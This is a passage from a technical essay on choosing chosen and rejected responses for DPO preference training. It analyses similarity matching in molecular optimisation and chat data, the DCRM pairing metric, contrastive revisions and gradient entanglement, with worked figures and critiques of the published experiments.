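| C | 3.7 | 0.52 | Neither | Widest band |
| D | 3.3 | 0.61 | Low | Strictest band |
| E | 2.9 | 0.88 | Low | Fails filter, too close to parents |

Best-versus-worst pairing sets A against E. Their scores differ by 1.4, but A hardly resembles its parents and E nearly copies one of them. If many pairs look like this, the model may learn to move away from the parents, whether or not that is why A scored well. Matched-similarity pairing sets B against D. The score margin is smaller, at 0.8, but the two are almost equally close to the prompt, so the model can't learn from this pair whether to stay near the parents.

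The outcome depends heavily on which candidates are available. Without D, the only molecule left in the low pool is E, which the filter has removed. The system then falls back on the bottom half of the scores and pairs B with C, with a margin of only 0.4.

If D instead stays in place with a similarity of 0.37, it passes the filter but is in none of the bands. The bottom-half fallback can then select either C or D, and if it selects D, the "matched" pair has similarities of 0.62 and 0.37. The algorithm allows this because it relaxes the rules for the chosen and rejected responses separately. A builder who wants both to come from the same band should widen the band for both at once and skip the prompt if the widest one fails.

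### Similar to the prompt, or to each other?

Ran and colleagues' algorithm compares each molecule with the parent molecule in the prompt. It never computes the similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, although the paper's appendix presents the method in terms of this pairwise similarity and the paper describes the paired molecules as structurally comparable. Two molecules can be equally similar to the parent without being similar to each other.

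For example, suppose a parent has 40 features. Candidate B loses 12 of them and gains 5 new ones, so it shares 28 of 45 features with the parent, a similarity of 0.62. Candidate D loses a different 12 and gains a different 5, so its similarity to the parent is also 0.62. But B and D share only 16 of 50 features, so their similarity to each other is 0.32. The algorithm would treat D the same way if it had made the same changes as B with only one new feature different, even though the similarity between B and D would then be 0.94.

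Tanimoto distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from B to D is at most the sum of their distances from the parent. If both candidates have a similarity of at least 0.60 to the parent, the distance between them is at most 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so their similarity to each other is at least 0.20. This is a weak guarantee, and at the lower edge of the filter, where both similarities to the parent are 0.35, there is no guarantee.

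Prompts with two parents make things worse. A builder has to combine two similarities into one, and the obvious way is to average them. Suppose the parents have a similarity of 0.30 to each other, one candidate has a similarity of 0.95 to the first parent and 0.30 to the second, and the other candidate has the reverse. Both candidates average 0.625, which is inside the strictest band of the worked example, but by the triangle inequality their similarity to each other can't exceed 0.40.

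The direct approach is to measure pairwise similarity and set a condition on it. *PairIT* (Lawrence, Vani and colleagues, 2026) matches molecules with each other this way, but uses the pairs for supervised training rather than DPO.

The choice between the two measures matters even more outside chemistry. MCCE's appendix also defines similarity for several other problems, using centres and radii for circle packing, and the customers, demand and distance on each route for delivery planning. Matching to the prompt makes sense for these problems if the prompt contains earlier solutions of the same kind as the response, and it also makes sense for tasks such as revising an essay or repairing a program. But if the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", an answer's similarity to it mostly reflects how much of the question the answer repeats. Two answers that repeat the same amount may have nothing else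 in common. For ordinary questions, a builder who wants comparable responses needs pairwise similarity.

### Where would the candidates come from?

The procedure seems to need a fair number of candidates for each prompt, but MCCE requests only two per model call. Ran and colleagues report about 3,471 calls for 5,000 candidates, or 1.4 per call, presumably because some of the molecules are invalid or duplicates. A prompt can collect more candidates only if the search chooses the same two parents again.

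A rough calculation shows how restrictive this is. Suppose that a candidate's score has nothing to do with its similarity, that similarities are normally distributed, and that the two candidates are independent. The chance that one is in the high pool, the other is in the low pool and both are in the widest band is

2 × (0.30 × 0.341)² ≈ 0.021

So about 2% of prompts would produce a pair without using the score fallbacks, and below 0.2% would for the strictest band. If the fallbacks to the top and bottom halves still apply the filter, the chance of getting any pair rises to 2 × (0.50 × 0.683)², or 23%. More than nine out of ten pairs would then depend on a fallback for at least one response. In reality, two molecules from one call have the same parents, so their scores are probably correlated, which makes it even harder to find one very good molecule and one very bad one.

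More candidates would help a lot. Under the same assumptions, the share of prompts that produce a pair without those fallbacks is:

| Candidates per prompt | Prompts with a pair from the high and low pools |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 20 | 78% |

The fallbacks are thus central to the method, but the paper's description of them is ambiguous. The "top 50%" could mean the top half of all candidates or the top half of the candidates for a given prompt. Under the second reading, if a prompt has two candidates, the better one becomes the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response, which is best-versus-worst pairing applied to the candidates that pass the filter.

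The random draw in step 7 is also ambiguous. If it comes from the pool for all prompts, it can return a molecule written for different parents. DPO can still use such a pair, but nobody has checked that the molecule resembles this prompt.

The paper links to the system's code, and the algorithm has an option to store the scores and similarities of each pair. Also recording which band or fallback each response came from would show how often the bands are used. If most pairs come from the fallbacks, the three nested bands have little effect, and any benefit comes mainly from the filter or from something else.

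Computing μ and σ from both models' outputs will not necessarily keep the pairs close to what Qwen itself would write, although Ran and colleagues expect it to, and this is another of their reasons for doing it. Suppose Qwen's similarities average 0.40 and GPT-4o's average 0.60, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, and each model supplies half the candidates. The pooled mean is 0.50 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.14, so the strictest band runs from 0.59 to 0.64. About 18% of GPT-4o's molecules fall in that band and only 2% of Qwen's, so the matched data would consist mostly of GPT-4o's molecules.

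### What happened to the loss

The most direct evidence for the method is in the paper's appendix, which compares the loss with and without the similarity filter. Ran and colleagues report that the similarity method made training significantly more stable. An earlier version of the paper plots the loss for a run with the method. The loss falls gradually, with occasional sharp peaks that get lower over time. Ran and colleagues attribute these peaks to the arrival of new training pairs.

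New pairs are a plausible cause, partly because the reference model is always the original, untrained Qwen. Once the policy has moved away from it, a new pair can start with a large positive or negative margin. A pair that starts with a margin of −2 has a loss of 2.13, compared with 0.693 at the start of training. A batch of new pairs can therefore push the loss far above its initial level even if no two of them conflict.

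Even if the curve with the filter is smoother for reasons other than chance, at least three explanations don't involve conflicting responses.

The two curves show the loss on different sets of pairs, because the filter changes the examples as well as the model's training. A more uniform set of examples gives a steadier average loss, even if the model learns nothing from it.

Matching may also act like a lower learning rate. If making the responses in a pair more alike halves the length of the difference between their gradients, a small step moves the margin only a quarter as far. Ran and colleagues could have tested this by training on the original pairs with a lower learning rate.

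The filter may also stabilise training by removing unusual molecules, regardless of how the rest are paired. A molecule unlike anything in its prompt may contain tokens to which Qwen assigns very low probability, and such tokens tend to produce large gradients. To test this, one could apply the filter in step 2, then pair the best remaining candidate with the worst, ignoring the bands. If training is just as smooth, the matching isn't needed.

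Each of these would still be a good reason to use the method, but they lead to different advice. If the learning rate was the problem, a builder can change that one setting and keep all the data. If outliers were the problem, a simple filter is enough.

### Did the search find better molecules?

A steadier loss is useful only if the resulting model is better, so the next table compares the full system with versions that use one model, no training, or a different kind of training. Top-1 fitness is the fitness of the best molecule in a run. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible trade-offs between the five objectives the search covered, so it reflects both variety and quality. The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs.

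| System | Top-1 fitness | Hypervolume | Unique | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 4.07 ± 0.04 | 0.516 ± 0.102 | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-4o alone | 4.16 ± 0.15 | 0.661 ± 0.214 | 70% | 90% |
| Both, no training | 4.19 ± 0.15 | 0.695 ± 0.189 | 75% | 84% |
| Both, reinforcement learning | 4.19 ± 0.17 | 0.709 ± 0.219 | 68% | 89% |
| Both, supervised fine-tuning | 4.24 ± 0.25 | 0.709 ± 0.288 | 57% | 91% |
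| Both, DPO with matched pairs | 4.35 ± 0.17 | 0.847 ± 0.138 | 66% | 82% |

DPO has the highest average on both measures of quality, but over five runs the differences are small compared with the noise. The gap of 0.11 between DPO and supervised fine-tuning is less than one standard error (√(0.17²/5 + 0.25²/5) = 0.135), and the gap of 0.16 between DPO and reinforcement learning is about 1.5 standard errors. Neither would pass a conventional significance test, which requires about 2.3 standard errors with so few runs. The advantage over Qwen alone is much clearer, at 3.6 standard errors, but that comparison also adds GPT-4o to the system.

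The number of runs is uncertain, because the ICML version reports five and the earlier version reports ten with the same means and standard deviations. With ten runs, the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning would be borderline significant, and the difference between DPO and supervised fine-tuning would still not be significant. If every method started from the same sets of random molecules, comparing them run by run could be more precise, but that requires the individual results.

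Ran and colleagues tried many settings for each kind of training and reported the best, which adds some more doubt. Picking the best of several noisy averages makes a method look better than it is. If five settings were truly equally good, each with a standard error of 0.076 (DPO's figure for five runs), the best would come out about 0.09 too high on average, nearly as much as DPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning. This is fair to all the methods if each gets the same number of tries, but small gaps still deserve little weight.

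The group's earlier system used GPT-4o without training any model, and had the same five objectives, random starting molecules and a budget of 5,000 evaluations. Its average top-1 fitness was 4.276, higher than the supervised and reinforcement learning versions of MCCE and 0.07 below the DPO version. The score was 4.07 with one molecule per call, 4.28 with two and 4.21 with three. This search setting, which is unrelated to preference pairs, can therefore matter more than the choice between DPO and supervised fine-tuning.

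MCCE had better top-1 fitness than the five methods from other groups, but three of them had slightly larger hypervolumes. The largest was 0.871, compared with 0.847 for MCCE.

### Did the training improve Qwen?

Most of these figures describe the whole search, in which GPT-4o plays a large part. Ran and colleagues also report results for each model. Within the DPO system, GPT-4o's best molecules had an average fitness of 4.35, the same as the whole system's, while Qwen's averaged 4.27. The best molecules therefore usually came from GPT-4o, which was not trained with DPO. GPT-4o alone reached only 4.16, so the trained Qwen may have helped by providing better parent molecules. This makes top-1 fitness a very indirect measure of how well Qwen's preference pairs were chosen.

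In a separate, more direct test of Qwen, Ran and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the original Qwen and the trained Qwen a prompt with no parent molecules and drew 1,000 molecules from each. The trained Qwen's scores were clearly higher than those of the other two models. This is good evidence that it learned something general about which molecules score well, since it had no parents to copy from.

However, the share of valid molecules fell from 84% with Qwen alone to 76% in the DPO system. One possible reason is likelihood displacement, which may have shifted some probability to strings that aren't molecules. This is only a guess, because the parents in the prompts also differed between the two runs. Tracking the log-probabilities of chosen responses would show whether it is right.

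### The ablations

Ran and colleagues varied their matching rule in three ways as an ablation, which changes or removes one part of a method to see how much that part matters. They used the top and bottom 20% or 40% of scores instead of 30%, a single similarity band instead of three, and similarity between embeddings of the molecules instead of fingerprints. They again ran each version five times, and the differences between versions were smaller than the spread between runs.

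Five runs are too few to show whether the method is robust. This result could mean that the details don't matter, or that they do and the experiment was too small to reveal it. With a standard deviation of 0.17, an experiment needs about 45 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 in fitness. Five runs can reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 or more, which is larger than the entire gap between Qwen alone and the full system.

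The ablation table also lacks the most important row, DPO on the original high-against-low pairs. Every version in the table uses some form of similarity matching. Ran and colleagues report results without matching for the loss curve but not for the quality of the molecules, so the 4.35 could be due entirely to DPO rather than to how they built the pairs. Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can't settle this, since those methods differ from DPO in much more than their choice of examples.

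The claim that matching improves data efficiency is also untested. Testing it would mean training on matched and unmatched pairs, with say 500, 1,000 and 2,000 of each, and comparing the results. Matching discards many candidates, and the filter alone removes about a third of them. Even if the model learns more from each matched pair, a builder might get a better model by using all the unmatched ones.

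## Keeping irrelevant differences out of a pair

If chosen responses usually differ from rejected ones in some irrelevant way, DPO learns that difference too. Preventing this is a better reason for similarity matching than steadying the loss, which was why Ran and colleagues matched molecules.

Suppose bullet points don't affect quality, but when only one response in a pair has them, it is the chosen one 70% of the time, perhaps because the model that writes the best answers also uses bullet points more often. As with labels split 70 to 30, the loss for this feature alone is lowest at a margin of 0.847 in favour of bullet points, so the model being trained learns to use them. If both responses have bullet points, or neither does, the feature largely cancels out of the margin and the model learns very little about it from that pair.

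Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested whether models learn this way. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on pairs of its own responses and had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answers from before and after training. The same differences appeared in similar proportions, whether they were relevant, such as helpfulness, or irrelevant, such as tone. When they trained LLaMA-2 to prefer one model's answers over another's, it also started using emojis as the preferred model did.

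A good pair has a large difference in quality and few other differences. Builders can estimate the quality difference with a reward model or a judge. To limit the other differences, they need to measure how similar the two responses are, but all the common measures miss some kinds of difference.

### Measuring how alike two responses are

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The units can be characters, words or tokens. Jaccard similarity is the Tanimoto formula applied to the distinct words in two texts. The table compares three sentences with "Take 5 mg with food", counting in words and ignoring capitals.

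| Sentence | Edit distance | Jaccard similarity | Change in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 50 mg with food | 1 | 0.67 | Ten times the dose |
| With food take 5 mg | 4 | 1.00 | None |
| Have five milligrams at mealtimes | 5 | 0.00 | None |

The first sentence would make an excellent rejected response because it matches the original except for a dangerous mistake. The other two would be useless because they differ from the original only in style. Edit distance measures how much two responses differ, but it can't show whether the difference matters. For example, "Take 5 mg with meals" is also one edit away from the original, but it isn't a mistake.

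Edit distance also grows with length. Two 1,000-token essays that differ in a fifth of their tokens may be 200 edits apart, while two 100-token answers with nothing in common are at most 100 apart. Dividing by the length of the longer response corrects for this. Moving a paragraph is harder to correct for, because it usually counts as deleting the paragraph and inserting it again.

The log-probability difference is the absolute difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. A builder who sampled the responses from that model already has these values. However, two responses that take entirely different approaches can be equally probable, which makes the difference zero. Length also affects the difference. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 400-token response has a log-probability of −200 and a 300-token response has −150, so the difference is 50 however similar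 their style.

Embeddings come closer to comparing meaning. The cosine between two responses' embeddings is near 1 when the texts mean similar things. The mealtimes paraphrase should therefore score high, but the overdose may well score high too. Responses to one prompt also share a topic, so their cosines tend to cluster near the top of the scale, and a builder should check the spread in the actual data before picking a threshold.

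Tanimoto similarity between molecular fingerprints also misses some differences. A basic fingerprint doesn't record how many times each group of atoms occurs, so two long carbon chains of different lengths can have the same fingerprint. Standard fingerprints don't record handedness either, so two mirror-image molecules have a similarity of 1 even if one is an effective drug and the other does nothing.

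### Quality difference per unit of distance

Since no distance can tell good differences from bad ones, Huang and Goyal divide an estimate of the useful difference by an estimate of the total difference. They call the result the distance-calibrated reward margin, or DCRM:

DCRM = [σ(score margin) − 0.5] / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The top of the fraction is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0.5 as the margin grows. The edit distance is in tokens, and the 1 prevents division by zero.

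Suppose a builder has three possible pairs for one prompt:

| Pair | Score margin | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | DCRM × 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 0.040 | 500 | 99 | 1.7 |
| Good against poor | 0.030 | 250 | 49 | 2.5 |
| Two near-copies | 0.005 | 30 | 9 | 3.1 |

For the second pair, σ(0.030) − 0.5 is 0.0075, and dividing by 300 gives 0.000025. It ranks above the first pair because its score margin is only a quarter smaller, while its distance is half as large. The third pair ranks highest, but its margin is so small that it may be a reward model error. A builder could guard against this by requiring a minimum score margin before ranking the pairs, especially as pairs of near-identical responses can also do harm.

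The scale of the scores also matters. ArmoRM, the reward model in these experiments, typically gives margins of a few hundredths, where the numerator is about a quarter of the margin. With a judge who scores from 1 to 10, a margin of 4 would give a numerator of 0.482 and a margin of 8 would give 0.4997. These values are so close that the choice between the two pairs would depend almost entirely on distance, so the builder should rescale the scores first.

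### Do pairs with a higher DCRM train better models?

Huang and Goyal compared three ways of building a dataset from 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The first takes five responses from the same model and pairs the best with the worst. The second pairs a response from Gemma-2-9B with one from Mistral-7B and uses a reward model to pick the better one. The third uses the same pairs but always labels Gemma's response as chosen, because Gemma is the stronger model overall.

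The next table shows the results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The last column is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. A judge compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and a statistical correction offsets the judge's bias towards long answers. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.57%.

| Responses | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Score margin | DCRM × 100,000 | Win rate (%) |
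|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2's own | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.36 |
| Gemma's | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.89 |
| Mistral's | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.49 |
| Gemma and Mistral, higher score chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.13 |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.26 |

Ranking the datasets by DCRM gives exactly the same order as ranking them by win rate, but the datasets also differ in where their responses came from, and models often learn best from their own. LLaMA-3.2-1B is an exception, since training on Gemma's responses gave it a higher win rate than training on its own, 24.57% against 22.80%. Gemma's responses were closer to each other than LLaMA-3.2's were, on both distances, but their DCRM was less than half as high because their score margins were much smaller. Gemma is also a far bigger model than LLaMA-3.2-1B, which may be the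 real reason its responses worked so well.

Across a wider range of datasets, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in win rate. The correlations for its parts were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for log-probability difference and 0.43 for score margin. Closer pairs and bigger margins both tended to go with better results, but DCRM correlated only slightly more strongly with improvement than log-probability difference alone. Huang and Goyal list 13 datasets for these figures. If each supplied one data point, the 95% confidence interval for 0.59 would run from about 0.06 to 0.86, which is too wide to rank the four measures. On two other chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, the correlations with DCRM were 0.49 and 0.20.

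Re-pairing is a better test because it keeps the pool of responses fixed. For each prompt, Huang and Goyal selected the pair of existing responses with the highest DCRM instead of the highest score margin. Five responses from one model give only ten pairs, so this takes almost no compute compared with sampling and scoring. In the mixed pools, which have five responses from each of two models, the chosen and rejected responses still had to come from different models.

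| Model trained | Source of responses | Largest score margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Itself | 22.36 | 22.41 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral | 15.49 | 17.42 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma and Mistral | 16.20 | 16.82 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Itself | 22.80 | 24.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Mistral | 19.43 | 21.73 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Gemma and Mistral | 21.72 | 24.53 |
| Gemma-2B | Itself | 27.03 | 28.08 |
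| Gemma-2B | Mistral | 22.96 | 26.71 |
| Gemma-2B | Llama-3 and Mistral | 24.41 | 26.14 |

All nine win rates went up, by 1.8 points on average. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 22% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and most of these gains would be weak evidence on their own. But nine gains in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance. The average gain was about 1 point when the model trained on its own responses and 2.2 points when other models wrote them. Samples from one chat model are often fairly similar already, which leaves less to gain from matching.

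For LLaMA-3.2's own responses, re-pairing reduced the average score margin by 15%, the edit distance by 18% and the log-probability difference by 47%. The closer match is worth the smaller margin, but it isn't clear that re-pairing worked by removing irrelevant differences. The prominent differences that GPT-4o-mini listed hardly changed. The share that were both relevant and in the chosen response's favour rose from 43.3% to 44.8% for LLaMA-3.2 and fell from 41.8% to 41.5% for LLaMA-2, so more than half were still differences that the builder didn't want. The test is limited, though, because GPT-4o-mini always named three differences, so its lists couldn't show whether a pair had fewer of them.

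### Closeness alone is not enough

Huang and Goyal got their most useful result by building new pairs from the same pool of LLaMA-2 responses, each time leaving out part of the DCRM formula.

| Rule for choosing the pair | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 12.57 |
| Largest score margin | 22.36 |
| Highest DCRM | 22.41 |
| DCRM without log-probability difference | 22.10 |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.04 |
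| Smallest total distance, ignoring scores | 14.81 |
| Smallest edit distance, ignoring scores | 13.97 |
| Smallest log-probability difference, ignoring scores | 15.89 |

Choosing pairs by similarity alone cut the win rate from 22.41% to 14.81%, which removed more than three-quarters of the benefit of DPO. Two responses that are similar in every way are usually similar in quality too, so this rule also removes the quality differences that DPO learns from. If only one criterion can be applied, the score margin is the better choice. Similarity helps in choosing among pairs that already have a good margin.

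The best row leaves out edit distance, but that isn't a reason to drop it, because the same model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 16.07% to 14.61% without it. With responses from Mistral, the full formula did slightly better than either shortened one. For LLaMA-2's own responses, edit distance averages 427 and the other distance 32, so edit distance makes up most of the sum and removing it changes the rule a great deal. Dividing each distance by its average before adding them would be an easy improvement to try.

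Re-pairing by raw edit distance didn't make the trained models' answers shorter, although such a distance might also be expected to favour short responses, since they need fewer edits. LLaMA-2's answers averaged 1,530 characters after ordinary pairing and 1,561 after re-pairing.

### Molecules that share a scaffold

Chemists have a more precise idea of what should stay the same. When they improve a promising compound, they usually keep its scaffold, meaning its ring systems and the links between them, and change what is attached. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models*, build this habit into the data. Their filters are much stricter than MCCE's and apply to the two molecules directly:

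1. Predict the properties of molecules from the ZINC database and form pairs in which one molecule is better. Keep the half with the largest differences, subject to a minimum such as 0.2 for binding to the dopamine receptor DRD2. (Here strong binding is the goal, whereas MCCE aimed for weak binding.)
2. Drop pairs with a Tanimoto similarity below 0.6.
3. Keep a pair only if replacing a single fragment turns one molecule into the other.
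4. Require the largest structure common to both to cover about 90% of the larger molecule.
5. Turn what remains into triplets of a scaffold, a better molecule and a worse one.

Each triplet has the scaffold in its prompt and the two molecules as its chosen and rejected responses. Xiong and colleagues describe the last step, building the triplets, in two ways. Their algorithm converts each filtered pair into one triplet, so the two responses have passed every similarity check against each other. The method described in their text groups all the molecules with the same scaffold and ranks them. The algorithm is safer to copy, because the other method could pair two molecules that were never checked against each other.

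Strict filters quickly reduce the number of usable pairs. More than 116,000 pairs remained for DRD2 alone, but only 2,349 improved both DRD2 binding and two other properties.

Xiong and colleagues then varied the similarity filter while holding other things steady. For each of eight properties, they drew 2,000 pairs from each of six similarity bands, with the same spread of property differences in every band. After training, the model proposed 20 new versions of each test molecule, and a scoring program picked the best. The table gives the results for DRD2. Relative improvement is the change in the property divided by its starting value, so a rise from 0.03 to 0.80 is a relative improvement of about 26.

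| Similarity of training pairs | Similarity of output to source | Relative improvement | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.19 | 25.55 | 99.8 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.41 | 12.87 | 96.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.60 | 6.08 | 89.0 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.64 | 5.28 | 84.4 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.68 | 4.12 | 82.8 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.71 | 3.34 | 76.0 |

Closer training pairs led to smaller edits. Output similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.71, while relative improvement fell from 25.55 to 3.34. Most of the gain in similarity was reached by the 0.5–0.6 band, which Xiong and colleagues recommend as a compromise. Improvement fell less sharply for other properties. For GSK3β, it halved from 7.25 to 3.62, but the success rate rose from 93.4% to 99.8%.

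This sweep probably used supervised fine-tuning, so its result shouldn't be applied to DPO. Xiong and colleagues don't state the training method, but the data were pairs of a source molecule and an improved one, which is their format for supervised fine-tuning. In that setting the source is the prompt and the improved molecule is the target, so a model trained only on small edits learns to make small edits. In DPO the two similar molecules would be the chosen and rejected responses, and their similarity would not teach the model to stay close to any particular molecule.

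The second sweep has the same limitation and a more serious problem, which is that the paper contradicts itself about the order of the bands. Xiong and colleagues fixed the similarity at 0.7–0.8 and trained on nine bands of property difference, again with 2,000 pairs in each. From the first band to the last, relative improvement fell from 3.88 to 1.50 for DRD2 and from 8.97 to 4.69 for pLogP, a measure related to how well a molecule dissolves in fat. In the captions, the first band has the largest differences, but in the discussion it has the smallest, so it is unclear whether the results favour large or small gaps. The captions are more plausible, because a model that imitates large improvements should produce larger improvements, and the outputs in the first band were also slightly less similar to their source molecules. Until this is resolved, the sweep isn't a sound basis for choosing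 a score margin.

A third sweep, which definitely used DPO, varied the learning rate and β with the scaffold triplets. On the hardest task, which combined four properties, the fine-tuned model had a success rate of 51.8% and an output similarity of 0.52 before DPO. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and β = 0.1, DPO raised the success rate to 82.0% but cut the similarity to 0.27. Raising β to 0.5 gave a success rate of 72.2% and a similarity of 0.34. The outputs moved a long way from the source molecules even though the chosen and rejected molecules were close matches. This makes sense because if both responses keep the scaffold, no pair penalises a molecule that abandons it. To make the model preserve something, a builder has to include rejected responses that fail to preserve it or hold the policy closer to the reference model.

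Like Ran and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues do not include DPO on unmatched pairs as a control. They compare DPO on matched triplets with supervised fine-tuning and with other systems.

### Rewriting a poor answer

Another option is to make a close pair instead of searching for one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) took an answer from the model they wanted to train and asked a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, to improve it while changing as little as possible. The original became the rejected response and the revision became the chosen one. In one example, the original counted two Parisian restaurants in a table, and the revision corrected the count to three and kept the same outline.

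They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each with several loss functions. The table shows the changes in score after DPO, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Before DPO, the model scored about 41% on both.

| Chosen and rejected responses | Jaccard similarity (%) | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
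|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over original | 43.1 | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Better over worse of the model's own answers | 39.1 | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Better over worse of other models' answers | 18.1 | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| Fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer over the model's own | 24.4 | −5.00 | −3.10 |

The strongest evidence for close pairs is in the first and last rows. In both, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response and Llama wrote the rejected one, but revising Llama's response beat writing a fresh one by 5.6 points on one version and 8.2 on the other. Fresh answers differ from Llama's in many ways unrelated to correctness, and the model presumably learned those differences too. But the gap could also arise because a light revision consists mostly of Llama's own words, which makes it a more probable response for Llama than a fresh answer would be.

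The comparison between the first two rows is less encouraging for revision. Two ordinary samples from the same model were nearly as similar as an answer and its revision. With DPO, the ordinary samples worked better on one version and about equally well on the other. They also need a stronger model only for judging, not for rewriting.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' headline gain of 7.65 points came from training on revised pairs with a different loss, APO-zero, which separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. With that loss, revisions beat the model's own judged answers by 3 points on the June version and 0.6 on the August one. Minimal revision may therefore need a loss that stops the chosen response from becoming less likely. All these figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, selected using the benchmark itself, so they somewhat overstate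 every method's performance.

Revision can also introduce a consistent difference, such as length. If the reviser tends to add text, the model learns to write more. After DPO on revised pairs, the model's answers to AlpacaEval prompts grew by 966 characters, compared with 341 after DPO on its own judged answers. The builder can tell the reviser to keep the length the same and then check that it did.

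### Comparing answers that use the same method

Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in both strategy and execution. Suppose a judge gives 0.5 to a poor strategy executed well and 0.4 to a good strategy executed badly. Training on this pair teaches the model to execute carefully, but also to prefer the poor strategy. If both solutions use the same strategy, the pair can only teach execution.

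Mohsin and colleagues make this argument for splitting Continuous-Utility DPO into two phases. The first pairs the best of eight strategies with each of the others, to teach the model which strategy to choose. The second is supposed to compare solutions within one strategy. For these pairs, the model tries to repair its low-scoring solutions without changing the strategy, and the repaired version becomes the chosen response. Of 3,600 original solutions, 1,247 scored below 0.4 and went through this process, and 88% of those then scored at least 0.6.

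Mixed pairs are better described as confounded than as sending conflicting signals, which is how Mohsin and colleagues describe them. A single pair can't show whether the strategy or the execution earned the higher score, but many varied pairs can, because a good strategy will win more often than it loses when execution varies at random. Matching on strategy separates the two effects with less data. Matching matters most when strategy and execution quality are correlated, for example if the judge favours a tidy-looking strategy that the model also executes well.

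After the first phase, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model picked the best strategy 76% of the time, up from 44%, but its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose only from 48.3% to 49.2%. After the second phase, its accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 49.3% for ordinary DPO on right-or-wrong labels. Surprisingly, most of the improvement in accuracy came in the second phase, which was meant to hold strategy constant.

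The second phase is weak evidence for matching because most of its pairs compared solutions that used different strategies. Mohsin and colleagues sampled only one original solution per strategy, so two originals for the same problem always use different strategies. By their count, 1,989 of the 2,680 pairs in the second phase compared two originals, so at most 691 pairs (26%) can have compared solutions within one strategy. The most common pairings they list for that phase also combine different strategies, such as numerical and step-by-step. The gain could have come from the repaired solutions, a wider mix of score margins or more training.

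The same experiments include Step-DPO, a 2024 method that matches pairs even more closely. Its two solutions are identical up to some step, where one goes right and the other goes wrong. On the DeepMath benchmark, Step-DPO raised the same model's accuracy from 64.2% to 66.8%, Continuous-Utility DPO raised it to 69.8%, and using one after the other raised it to 71.9%. Pairs that isolate a single error seem to teach something useful, but they can't teach a model to try a different approach, because both solutions start with the same one.

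## When the two responses are too much alike

When the two responses in a pair are too similar, likelihood displacement can make both less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other responses that may be worse than either. Pairs that differ in a single detail carry this risk, even though they seem ideal for teaching a model that detail.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) calls displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Ordinary chat questions have many good answers, so displacement may do no harm. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links this to the finding that DPO often makes models worse at mathematics.

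### How lowering one response lowers the other

Write g⁺ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g⁻ for that of the rejected one. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small DPO step does to each response:

change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C × (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻)

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C × (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²)

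C is the learning rate times β times the pair's weight, so it is always positive. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. It appears in both lines, so the change in each response's probability depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement.

A model with only two parameters is enough to show the effect. The changes in this table are in units of C.

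| g⁺ | g⁻ | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| (1, 0) | (1.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

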